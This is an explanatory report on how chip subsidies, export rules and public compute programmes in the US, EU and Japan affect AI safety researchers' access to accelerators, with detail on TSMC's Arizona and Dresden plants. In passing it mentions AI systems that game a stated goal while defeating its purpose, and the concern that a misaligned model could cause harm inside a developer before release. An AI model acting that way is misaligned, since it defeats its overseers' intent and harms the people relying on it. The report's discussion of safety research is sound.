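# Compute access for AI safety research under government conditions on chip supply

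## What safety researchers need and how chips reach them

An AI accelerator is a chip that quickly does the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H200. Governments attach conditions to the supply of these chips. They subsidise factories that meet set criteria, license exports on set terms, tax imports, and buy computing time for chosen groups of users. The United States, the European Union, Japan, China and the United Kingdom all do some of this, mostly for reasons of national security and industrial policy.

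AI safety research, the work of making AI systems less likely to cause harm, needs accelerators too. Researchers range from doctoral students who share a server to staff at the companies that build the largest models. Their compute access is their practical ability to run work on accelerators. Whether a supply condition improves that access depends on the kind of research they do and on where the condition applies between the factory and the researcher.

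*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines why governments use chips to govern AI. Hardware is harder to copy than data, algorithms and trained models. Governments can detect large clusters of chips, count chips and keep particular buyers from getting them, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps of production. The paper considers policies for monitoring, enforcing rules and steering computing power toward beneficial uses. It also advises governments not to regulate small-scale computing, which includes most safety research outside the large companies.

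### The route from factory to researcher

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and send the designs to a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that keeps the processor supplied with data. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory dies into one working accelerator. Chips can't be used for training until they are packaged, so a country can pay for a leading factory and still depend on another country for the finished product. Server makers mount the accelerators, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators add power, cooling and networking.

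| Step | Who acts | Supply condition that bites here |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer | Export limits on performance, which in US rules turn on a speed measure, total processing performance |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Factory subsidy; export controls on chipmaking machines |
| Memory and packaging | Memory maker, packaging plant | Factory subsidy, where its criteria include these steps |
| Shipment across a border | Exporter, importer | Export licence; import tariff |
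| Server and data centre | Server maker, cloud company, public agency | Tariff on servers; public purchase |
| Use | Researcher | Allocation rules of a publicly funded computer |

A factory subsidy binds the manufacturer, and its terms concern what the factory makes and where. The factory sells to a chip designer, which sells mostly to server makers and cloud companies, so several sales separate a safety researcher from the public money. An export licence binds the exporter and determines which foreign buyers may have a chip. It can change how many chips remain for everyone else, but it does not by itself direct any of them to a laboratory. The importer pays a tariff, which affects researchers only if it raises the prices they pay. With public purchase, the government owns or rents the machine and can choose who uses it.

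Safety researchers can get compute in four ways. They can buy accelerators, rent them, receive an allocation from a university, donor or public programme, or use a model through a company's service without controlling the hardware.

Buying chips used to be cheaper than renting them for those who had the capital. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) put the price of a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve an equivalent machine on Amazon's cloud for five years. Renting has since become harder. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (October 2026), the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. Cloud providers had moved to multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% due upfront, and some required a guarantor. One start-up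 needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. The article is about companies, but a university group with a two-year grant and no guarantor is presumably in a worse position than a start-up with venture capital.

Allocation programs let researchers apply for compute instead of paying for it. Governments run them on national research computers, and donors run private ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies language models, uses grants and donated cloud services, as its director Stella Biderman explained in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025).

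### Four kinds of safety research

Theoretical safety research needs almost no compute because it produces definitions and proofs, such as a formal account of when a system can score well on a stated goal while defeating the goal's purpose. Extra accelerators would not speed this work up much.

Interpretability, which studies the internal workings of a trained model, and fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, both need the model's parameters and enough hardware to run it. Both usually rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This work can require little hardware. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) addressed the known problem that training a model to reason better can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. They prefixed harmful requests with an instruction to refuse, let the model write out its own reasoning, discarded the answers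 that a separate filter judged unsafe, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the average failure rate over four safety tests fell from 35.3% to 17.4%, while the average reasoning score changed little, from 64.9% to 64.4%. All the experiments, which covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, ran on two H100s.

Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and has sold newer generations since. Computers somewhat behind the newest are therefore good enough for this kind of work, and a public programme loses little by buying older chips.

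Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Researchers often do this through a company's application programming interface (API), sending prompts and recording the answers. Their budget for queries and the company's usage limits then restrict how much they can test. Owning accelerators helps only with open-weight models or with supporting work such as scoring answers.

Experiments that train large models from scratch are expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, examines whether writing about AI in a model's training data shapes how the model later behaves. The researchers couldn't test this on a finished model because they needed to vary the training data, so they trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) each. For one version, they filtered most discussion of AI out of the data. In two others, synthetic documents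 about misbehaving or well-behaved AI systems made up roughly 1% of the data.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that retraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model the same size as those in *Alignment Pretraining*, on about 300 billion tokens would take 170 days on four A100s or 32 days on eight H100s. Scaled up by the number of tokens, the four training runs of *Alignment Pretraining* would take a university roughly three years on the four A100s or seven months on the eight H100s, so the age and number of its chips determine whether the study happens at all.

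How much of the field falls under each heading is uncertain. The closest thing to a count is *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored 477 of them by how far the central result depended on the most capable models of its time. It rated 64.4% as needing no model or only a weaker one, 32.9% as helped by stronger models, and 2.7% as impossible without them. The first group included all 43 theory contributions and 86.5% of the interpretability work, whereas stronger models had helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks.

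These scores warrant some caution because the analyst hand-checked only ten labels. The classifier matched five of them exactly, though none of the disagreements involved the top category. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably greatest. The scores measure how much researchers need capable models, not how many chips they need. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, used a small model but a great deal of computation, while an evaluator who queries the most capable model on the market may own no accelerators.

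### Why chips do not replace access to unreleased models

Outside researchers can't run an unreleased model, however many chips they have, because its parameters are on the developer's servers. They also lack the computing power to train an equivalent. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Marketplace that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs.

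Outside testers therefore work on the developer's terms. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers had days to study a model before release, where they once had weeks. They often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and hit its cap before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said both limits arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, since a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any release. That would require even earlier access, which developers can grant or refuse regardless of chip supply.

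More chips could ease part of this. A developer with spare capacity has less reason to ration testers' access, and Axios also reports that the cost of computing is pricing evaluators out of larger tests. Outsiders can sometimes train their own models instead. EleutherAI did this to study how to keep a model from giving out bioweapon instructions, because the work requires control over training that commercial models do not offer. This method works for questions that can be studied on a smaller model, but not for finding out what a particular unreleased system will do.

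### What is known about the shortage

The most frequently quoted figures on academic compute come from a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, and they are now out of date. Over three weeks in April 2024, the researchers surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. For 41%, the cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which capped the size of model they could train. These percentages are only rough indications, because the 50 respondents were self-selected and about 60% were doctoral students. Allen and Taufer's November 2026 overview, *Who Gets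 to Do Computing Research?*, still relies on this survey for its picture of academic access.

A larger study reached the same number by another method. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They selected those on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Adding rejected and withdrawn submissions from one conference brought the total to 6,517 papers. They used a language model to extract hardware details from each paper, and also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

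Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Work on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than work on later stages. Academic and industrial papers did not differ clearly in GPU count, but industry dominated the upper range of arithmetic speed. More computing power was associated with more citations, though many well-cited papers came from institutions with little of it.

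Reporting is the weak point of this evidence, since only 16.5% of the papers gave a number of GPUs. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, partly for experiments left out of the final version. Shortages are even harder to infer from published work, because a group with four GPUs designs a study that needs only four, and the larger study it gave up on is never published.

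Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers with usable figures, median hardware capability rose from about 91 trillion operations per second to 1,248 trillion, the rated speed of four A100s. The A100, released in 2020, was still the most common model in 2025. The best-equipped fifth of papers held between 84% and 90% of all reported capability from 2020 to 2023, and papers with an industry author reported about 85% more capability than others after adjusting for year, venue and topic. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Chen and colleagues add that the divide increasingly concerns access to models, budgets and interfaces as well as ownership of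 GPUs. A paper that relies on a company's API may list no hardware.

Some earlier surveys cast doubt on whether compute was the main obstacle. In *Resource Democratization*, more than 500 AI researchers were more concerned about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and industry. A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps to explain the disagreement. Researchers who used more compute worried more about access to it, so an average over all researchers understates the concern of those who run the largest experiments.

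None of these surveys separates out safety researchers. Hao and colleagues sorted papers into fields that include security and explainable AI but not safety, and Chen and colleagues give no separate figure for safety. An online appeal, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, set out to gather such data. It lists obstacles such as university procurement rules and the hours that groups lose to running their own small servers, but it contains no results. The academic figures are the best available substitute, though probably a poor one for part of the field. Transformer describes safety research as moving out of universities into AI companies and non-profits, and the surveys of academics cover neither group.

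### Four questions to ask of a supply condition

If a subsidy agreement names only a manufacturer, the market determines who eventually uses the chips. Even when a programme names users, its wording can exclude some safety researchers. A programme open only to universities, for example, would leave out the non-profits where much safety research now takes place.

A condition that promises researchers access to compute needs to specify a quantity, because "access" without a number can turn out to be one connection shared among several testers. It also needs to specify the type of chip, because chips differ in speed. According to timings by Khandelwal and colleagues, four A100s can train a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days, while four RTX 3090s, the desktop cards that many laboratories own, take 77 days.

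A right to buy or rent chips is of little use to researchers who can't pay for them, and 85% of surveyed academics had no cloud budget. Even small fees can keep researchers from using free hardware. In the discussion under *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, one commenter described a Google programme that lends researchers its own accelerators free of charge. According to the commenter, some people with access to more than $50,000 a month of chip time never used it because they couldn't pay the accompanying cloud fees of less than $500.

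A commitment to provide compute can be enforced only if somebody has both the authority to act when the compute does not arrive and a penalty to apply. An agency that can reclaim a subsidy or refuse a licence has such a penalty, but it can use it only for duties that the condition contains. A researcher who has only a company's promise of computing time has no penalty to apply.

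## US CHIPS Act subsidies and the TSMC factories in Arizona

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Congress passed it after a worldwide chip shortage exposed weaknesses in American supply. It provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research and development. The Department of Commerce distributes the factory money as grants and loans.

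The Act also created a tax credit for chip factories, originally worth 25% of the qualifying investment. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. Any company with a qualifying factory can claim the credit. Most of the conditions come with the grants, because the Commerce Department chooses which companies receive them and negotiates terms with each one.

### Who receives grants and what they promise

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the awards in August 2026. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a company based abroad can apply, but it must spend the money on facilities in the United States and make commitments to its workers and the local community. The Commerce Department first invited applications from plants that make or package chips, and later added suppliers of materials and equipment. It considers each applicant's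 finances, customers, and construction and workforce plans, but gives the most weight to economic and national security.

The CHIPS Act directs the Commerce Department to give priority to projects that fill gaps in domestic supply across a range of process nodes, and Congress set aside $2 billion for older nodes. Much of the programme therefore has little to do with accelerators. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, the department added nine projects, with grants totalling $765 million, covering magnets, refined metals and the silicon-carbide chips that control electrical power. None will make the processors or memory used in accelerators.

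Older nodes still matter somewhat to AI. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI data centres had caused a shortage of power-management chips, which manufacturers make on nodes such as 90 nanometres. A subsidised factory for older chips could relieve that shortage if it made those chips.

Every recipient accepts limits on buying back its own shares. For ten years it also may not materially expand advanced chipmaking in China or other "countries of concern", and Commerce can reclaim the grant if it does. For 27 of the first 40 projects, Commerce also negotiated profit-sharing, under which a company pays the government part of any profit above a threshold. This was meant to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to argue for a larger grant. Commerce has since dropped profit-sharing for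 two projects, revised it for a third, and removed childcare requirements from some awards.

Since August 2025, Commerce has asked some companies for equity. Intel gave the department a 9.9% stake, worth $8.9 billion at the time and about $44.6 billion by July 2026. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave shares equal in value to its $277 million grant. For the newest awards, Commerce for the first time considered how much equity a company would offer when deciding the size of its award. Taxpayers may profit from these stakes, but the stakes don't give users any claim on the chips.

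### What Commerce can enforce

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded almost $32 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects. Thirty-three of the projects involve making chips and nine involve assembly, testing and packaging. Commerce pays in instalments as a company reaches milestones, such as completing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips.

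Each milestone has an anticipated date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. If the company misses a separate deadline for the whole project, Commerce may demand back money it has already paid.

GAO found that 11 companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026. All 24 met their due dates, and about half met their anticipated dates. Another 125 milestones were in progress, nine of them past the anticipated date. One company had delayed two projects by two years so that it could add a third elsewhere that would open sooner. Only the due dates carry a penalty, and they are later than the anticipated dates, so a company can fall well behind its original plan and still collect every payment.

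These figures leave out Intel. In August 2025 Commerce removed Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for the shares, and agreed to treat its six projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel has received 60% of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had disbursed by April 2026, yet Commerce no longer requires it to report progress on the original milestones. If an award included a research benefit as a condition, Commerce and the company could later agree to remove it in the same way.

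### Whether anyone has a right to buy the chips

The published terms set no requirements about who may buy the factories' chips. GAO describes the eligibility rules, selection criteria and award amendments without mentioning any such requirement. Commerce's summary of its award to TSMC, NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, lists limits on share buybacks and the China restrictions, but no class of customer that TSMC must serve. The contracts are longer than these summaries, so they may include a requirement that has not been reported. The closest criterion is commercial viability, for which Commerce considers an applicant's customers and the demand for its product. This favours factories that already have large buyers.

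Congress has once earmarked chip money for particular users, directing $3.5 billion of the $39 billion in CHIPS Act subsidies to Secure Enclave, a programme meant to create a secure supply of leading-edge chips for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. When the Commerce Department set its goals for the subsidies, it also considered which advanced chips the Energy Department's programmes would need. GAO does not mention a similar assessment for academic or safety researchers.

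It would be awkward to give safety researchers a right to buy chips from a foundry such as TSMC, which does not own the accelerators it makes. The Commerce Department could not simply order TSMC to sell some to a university. It could require TSMC to reserve wafers for a designer such as Nvidia, on condition that the designer supplied researchers, but it would then need a second agreement with the designer.

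Buying computers would be simpler. One per cent of TSMC's grant, $66 million, would pay for 330 servers with eight A100 chips each, or 2,640 chips, at the 2024 price of about $200,000 per server. Power, space and staff would cost extra.

### TSMC's plants in Phoenix

TSMC's award is the most relevant to accelerators because TSMC makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips. The Commerce Department offered it up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans towards three factories in Phoenix that would cost more than $65 billion. The grant covers about a tenth of the original project's cost.

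TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, of which the grant is only 2.5%. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while Wei attributed it to demand from American customers. On either account, the CHIPS grant did not cause most of the expansion.

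The first plant has mass-produced chips on TSMC's 4-nanometre-class N4 process since late 2024. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Blackwell, the generation of accelerators after the H100 and H200.

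The plant has other large customers. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, for products including phones, tablets and watches. AMD has tested server processors made there. The subsidy does not favour accelerators over phone chips, so customers' orders determine what the plant makes.

Manufacturing outside Taiwan costs TSMC more. The company expects its overseas plants to lower its company-wide gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in their early years and by 3 to 4 points later. It can absorb this reduction because its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first Phoenix plant was already contributing to profits. The grant offsets part of the cost of building in America, but TSMC has no obligation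 to pass it on as lower prices.

The second plant will use the 3-nanometre N3 process. TSMC (2022) originally planned to start production there in 2026, but Commerce's award summary gave 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked it to speed up. The target is now the third quarter of 2027.

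TSMC plans to make its 2-nanometre N2 chips and a variant called A16 at the third plant. Its official target is the end of the decade, but 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, put the earliest date at 2028. That looks feasible, since Chen gives September 2027 for the arrival of equipment at the third plant, and the second plant's schedule allows about nine months to a year between equipment arrival and production.

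TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, but has not given a production date. It also says it expects to eventually run A14, the generation after N2, in Phoenix.

### The lag behind Taiwan

In December 2026, the Phoenix site was two generations behind Taiwan, where TSMC began volume production of N2 chips in the last quarter of 2025. The gap will narrow if the later plants open on time.

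| Phoenix plant | Node | Start of volume production | Newest generation in Taiwan at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Late 2024 | N3 |
| Second | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | N2, including A16 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | 2028 at the earliest; official target is the end of the decade | N2 until late 2028, then A14 |

The lag looks longer when measured from the start of production on the same node in Taiwan. TSMC was increasing N3 production there in 2023, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, so Arizona will follow about four years later. For N2, the lag will be two to three years if the third Arizona plant opens in 2028, and four or five if it opens at the end of the decade.

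The main drawback of an older node is that its chips use more electricity. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25% to 30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed. If each earlier generation brought a similar saving, a processor two generations behind would need nearly twice the power for the same work. The extra power matters much less to a group with eight accelerators than to a company with 100,000.

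Most safety researchers would gain little from the newest node. The H100 is already enough for much of their work, and both it and Blackwell use a 4-nanometre-class process. TSMC also still earns most of its revenue from older generations. According to 周, N3 and the 5-nanometre generation, which includes N4, brought in 61% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 8% for N2.

Taiwan's own rules could prolong the lag. Taipei Times (2024) described a law that let chipmakers produce abroad only chips at least one generation behind those they made at home. About two months later, Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* reported that Taiwan had ended that limit. Taiwan then amended its Industrial Innovation Act to give a one-generation rule an explicit basis, which was expected to take effect by the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's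 *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*.

Later reports described a stricter, two-generation limit. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* presented it as a proposal, while TrendForce wrote that it had replaced the earlier standard. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported that, after TSMC announced its extra $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026, the Taiwanese government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan. It is unclear from these reports which limit applies.

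The one-generation rule would allow N3 production in Phoenix in 2027. Whether a two-generation rule would also allow it depends on how A16 is counted. If A16 is a generation of its own, N3 will be two generations behind and TSMC can proceed. If A16 is a version of N2, as Tom's Hardware describes it, N3 will be only one generation behind. By that count, TSMC could not bring N2 to Arizona until it had a successor to the A14 family, probably in the 2030s. TSMC is still preparing the second plant for 2027, so it presumably does not expect a two-generation rule to stop it.

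### Why an Arizona wafer does not stay in Arizona

The Blackwell wafers made in Arizona still need advanced packaging. In June 2026, all 11 of TSMC's advanced-packaging plants were in Taiwan. Its first in Arizona is still in early construction. Until it opens, TSMC has to send Arizona's accelerator wafers to Taiwan or rely on another company to package them.

Packaging is also in short supply. Wei said in July that TSMC's capacity was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed competition from the packaging method EMIB-T. As long as packaging is the limiting step, extra wafers from Arizona can only replace wafers from elsewhere, not increase the number of finished accelerators. TSMC expects its capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method most AI processors use, to grow by about 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, so the limit may not last.

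Once packaged, accelerators with dies made in Arizona join the same stock as those with dies made in Taiwan. Nvidia decides where to sell them, subject to export rules, and the CHIPS grant does not give American buyers priority.

TSMC plans capacity years ahead with chip designers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and it works with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of processor rather than auctioning them. Wei said that he would not raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. Customers secure capacity by placing large, early and credible orders. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) names Nvidia as TSMC's biggest customer, closely followed by Apple.

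Buyers compete on price later in the supply chain, when cloud companies and AI developers buy finished accelerators and smaller users rent them. A safety group with a two-year grant can't commit to buying wafers five years in advance, and it will rarely outbid a technology company for what is left.

### The turn from factories to research companies

Congress also told Commerce to spend part of the Act's $11 billion research fund on packaging. In January 2025 Commerce awarded $100 million each to three packaging projects. By July 2026 it had terminated one award and stopped payments on another, whose recipient then halted work. The third project had received no money.

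Commerce had earlier cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the non-profit that ran the new National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and academic institutions, and paying members could have used shared equipment and facilities. These were meant for developing chips, so AI safety researchers would have gained little from them. Still, the award tied CHIPS money to a right of access, which the factory grants do not include. In all, GAO counted $7.8 billion of cancelled research awards.

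On July 29, 2026, the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million from the research programme. The largest sum, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries to speed up work on optical links beside AI processors. Kepler would receive up to $245 million for a new type of memory, Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging, and Extropic up to $75 million for a processor that uses random thermal fluctuations to solve problems. The rest would pay for insulating materials, parts for optical links, and systems that detect counterfeit or malicious components.

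These projects are more relevant to the present shortages than magnets are. Faster memory or better packaging could let the industry build more accelerators from the same number of wafers. But the money pays for research, and Commerce must still complete its checks before it makes final awards. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new node and bring it to volume production. An untried type of memory or processor is unlikely to be much quicker, so most safety researchers will probably get no extra compute from these letters this decade.

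Commerce will take a minority stake in each of the seven companies. The call for proposals behind the new research awards also lets it ask for patent licences, royalties or a share of revenue. Time on the resulting hardware is another possible return, but Commerce has not announced such a term. As with the factory grants, the government expects a financial return and lets the market determine who gets access.

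### Whether greater supply eventually helps researchers

The best argument that factory subsidies help safety research is that they could indirectly make older chips cheaper. Safety researchers use very few chips by industry standards, and much of their work runs well on older ones. If subsidies lead to more factories and more accelerators, large companies can replace their machines sooner, and the older machines become cheaper to rent or buy. If the hourly price halves, a group with a fixed budget gets twice the computing time, even if officials didn't consider safety research when they granted the subsidies.

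About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the company completes the plants it has announced. If TSMC would not have built any of that capacity elsewhere, the Arizona plants will make its total at those nodes 43% larger. If they replace plants it would have built in Taiwan, they will add nothing. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between. TSMC is building 13 plants in Taiwan at the same time, which suggests that some of the Arizona capacity is additional, but customers' demand would have justified much of the expansion without a grant.

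A second argument concerns security of supply. An earthquake or a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cause a severe shortage, and small users would probably lose access first. Working plants in Arizona would reduce the shortage, but they can't fully protect against it as long as their accelerator wafers depend on packaging in Taiwan.

The usual reply is that large buyers will absorb whatever the factories produce, and recent experience supports this. TSMC expected its shipments of wafers for AI accelerators to be 11 times as high in 2026 as in 2022, yet H100 rental prices rose sharply in the year to October 2026. Prices might have risen further without the extra supply, but a researcher with a fixed budget could rent less computing time than a year earlier.

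TSMC does not expect this to change soon. Wei called the gap between supply and demand "very big" and predicted strong demand until 2029 or 2030. The company usually adds no capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC is expanding N3 because AI customers want more.

Wei said he could not rule out a dip in AI demand, and that his customers' demand forecasts are sincere individually but inaccurate when added together. TSMC therefore checks the progress of their data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. If AI demand fell sharply after the new plants opened, the factories would remain and the price of computing would probably drop. Researchers with secure funding would then benefit most from the capacity the CHIPS Act helped to build. Until then, the extra chips will probably go mainly to the companies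 that already buy most of them.

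## Subsidised chip factories in the European Union and Japan

The European Union and Japan also pay companies to build chip factories. Both require the factories to help in a shortage, which the published terms of the American grants do not. European officials can tell a subsidised factory to serve certain buyers first, while a subsidised factory in Japan must raise its output.

### The first-of-a-kind test

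EU law restricts what national governments may pay to companies, because a subsidy in one member country can draw business away from another. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can approve exceptions. For chip factories, it asks whether the plant is "first-of-a-kind", a term defined in the EU Chips Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023).

To pass, a facility must be new or substantially upgraded and must make chips, chipmaking equipment or key components for that equipment. It must also introduce an innovation, either in the product or in the way it is made, that is "not yet substantively present" in the EU and that no other company has already committed to bring there. The innovation can be in computing power, security, reliability, energy use, the process node, the wafer material or production efficiency.

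The comparison is only with the rest of the EU, so a process that TSMC has run in Taiwan for a decade can count as new if no European plant offers it. The Act's preamble confirms that existing nodes qualify. A plant may still qualify if a European laboratory already makes small batches with the same technology, but a rival's firm plan to build such a plant might disqualify it.

The Commission has approved a wide range of projects on this basis. According to Jones Day's *EU Geopolitical Risk Update*, the Commission cleared €495 million for GlobalFoundries in Dresden and €128 million for X-FAB in Erfurt in December 2025 because both would offer manufacturing services that Europe lacked. The GlobalFoundries expansion is intended for aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure. Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l'Europe*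 reports €66 million for a silicon-carbide plant and €222 million for a Carl Zeiss factory that will make optics for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The Zeiss project is the most relevant to AI because chipmakers use these machines to print the finest layers of accelerators, but those chipmakers are mostly in Asia and the United States.

A company that passes the test can apply for one of two statuses. An "integrated production facility" makes chips for its own business, while an "open EU foundry" also makes them for unrelated customers. Either status brings faster permits and preferential access to the EU's pilot lines, where companies try out new manufacturing methods. In return, the company must keep investing in innovation, train workers and show benefits beyond its own country. The status does not include a subsidy, which a national government pays and the Commission reviews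 separately under the state-aid rules.

These duties leave the company free to choose its customers in normal times. Some aid decisions mention researchers. Infineon, for example, received up to €920 million towards a €3.5 billion plant in Dresden, and IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that the company committed to giving research organisations access to test and prototype chips. That could help the few safety researchers who design hardware, such as chips that can prove what computation they have run, but it gives no computing time to those who want to study a model.

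### The Dresden plant

The largest subsidy under the Act went to the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), a joint venture of TSMC with the chipmakers Infineon and NXP and the car-parts and electronics company Bosch. TSMC owns 70% and the others 10% each. Germany is providing €5 billion, which the European Commission approved in August 2024 (*Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*, 2024). That is half the total cost of €10 billion given in Digital Watch's *European Commission approves €5 billion state aid for new microchip plant*. In Arizona, the CHIPS grant covered about a tenth of the cost of TSMC's original project.

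TSMC announced in 2023 that the plant would use its 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre processes, handle 40,000 wafers a month and start production by the end of 2027. TSMC began volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and at 16 nanometres in 2015. GlobalFoundries already made 28- and 22-nanometre chips in Dresden, so the plant's new contributions to Europe are presumably the 16/12-nanometre process, which uses a more advanced transistor, and outside customers' access to it.

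The plant is intended to supply makers of cars and industrial equipment. Its minority owners, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, all sell chips or electronics to those industries, so they are also its likely buyers. Cars and industrial equipment need chips that control engines, brakes and machines reliably for many years, and for most of these chips an older node is cheaper and good enough.

Accelerators are different because their buyers pay for speed and energy efficiency. Nvidia built its best accelerator of 2017, the V100, at this level, using TSMC's 12-nanometre process. The V100 could perform 125 trillion operations per second on AI arithmetic while drawing 300 watts. The H100, made on a 4-nanometre-class process, can perform almost 1,000 trillion at 700 watts. Matching the theoretical speed of one H100 would take eight V100s and more than three times the electricity. A new accelerator made in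 Dresden would also need fast memory and advanced packaging from elsewhere, so a chip designer has little reason to order one there.

ESMC did accept some public duties. Silicon Semiconductor's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* reports that ESMC promised to apply for open EU foundry status, give more support to European universities and obey priority orders in a crisis.

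### Priority orders in a crisis

A priority order requires a factory to make certain chips before anything else it has agreed to make. The Commission can issue one only after the Council, which represents the national governments, has declared a semiconductor crisis. The Council can declare a crisis only if serious disruption is causing significant shortages that keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, to the point of serious harm. It decides by qualified majority and can declare or extend the crisis stage for up to 12 months at a time.

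The Commission can then specify the product, the quantity and the deadline. The buyer pays a fair price, and the factory is not liable to other customers for contracts it has to break. A factory that intentionally or negligently refuses can face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with €1 billion in annual sales, that is about €41,000 a day. The duty applies to plants with either status and to other chip companies that accepted it in exchange for public support. A plant that loses its status remains bound for the period originally set.

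The European Parliament and Council limited the beneficiaries to companies in critical sectors that build chips into their products, and to companies that supply those sectors. To qualify, a company must also have tried to protect itself against the shortage. The 13 critical sectors include energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure, public administration and defence, but not research.

A national computing centre might argue that it counts as digital infrastructure. Even then, the order would probably go to the company that builds its servers. The Commission is also not allowed to order a product that the factory cannot make, so no order could produce an H100 in Dresden. An order for power-management chips is more plausible, since AI data centres have run short of them and Infineon makes power chips in Dresden.

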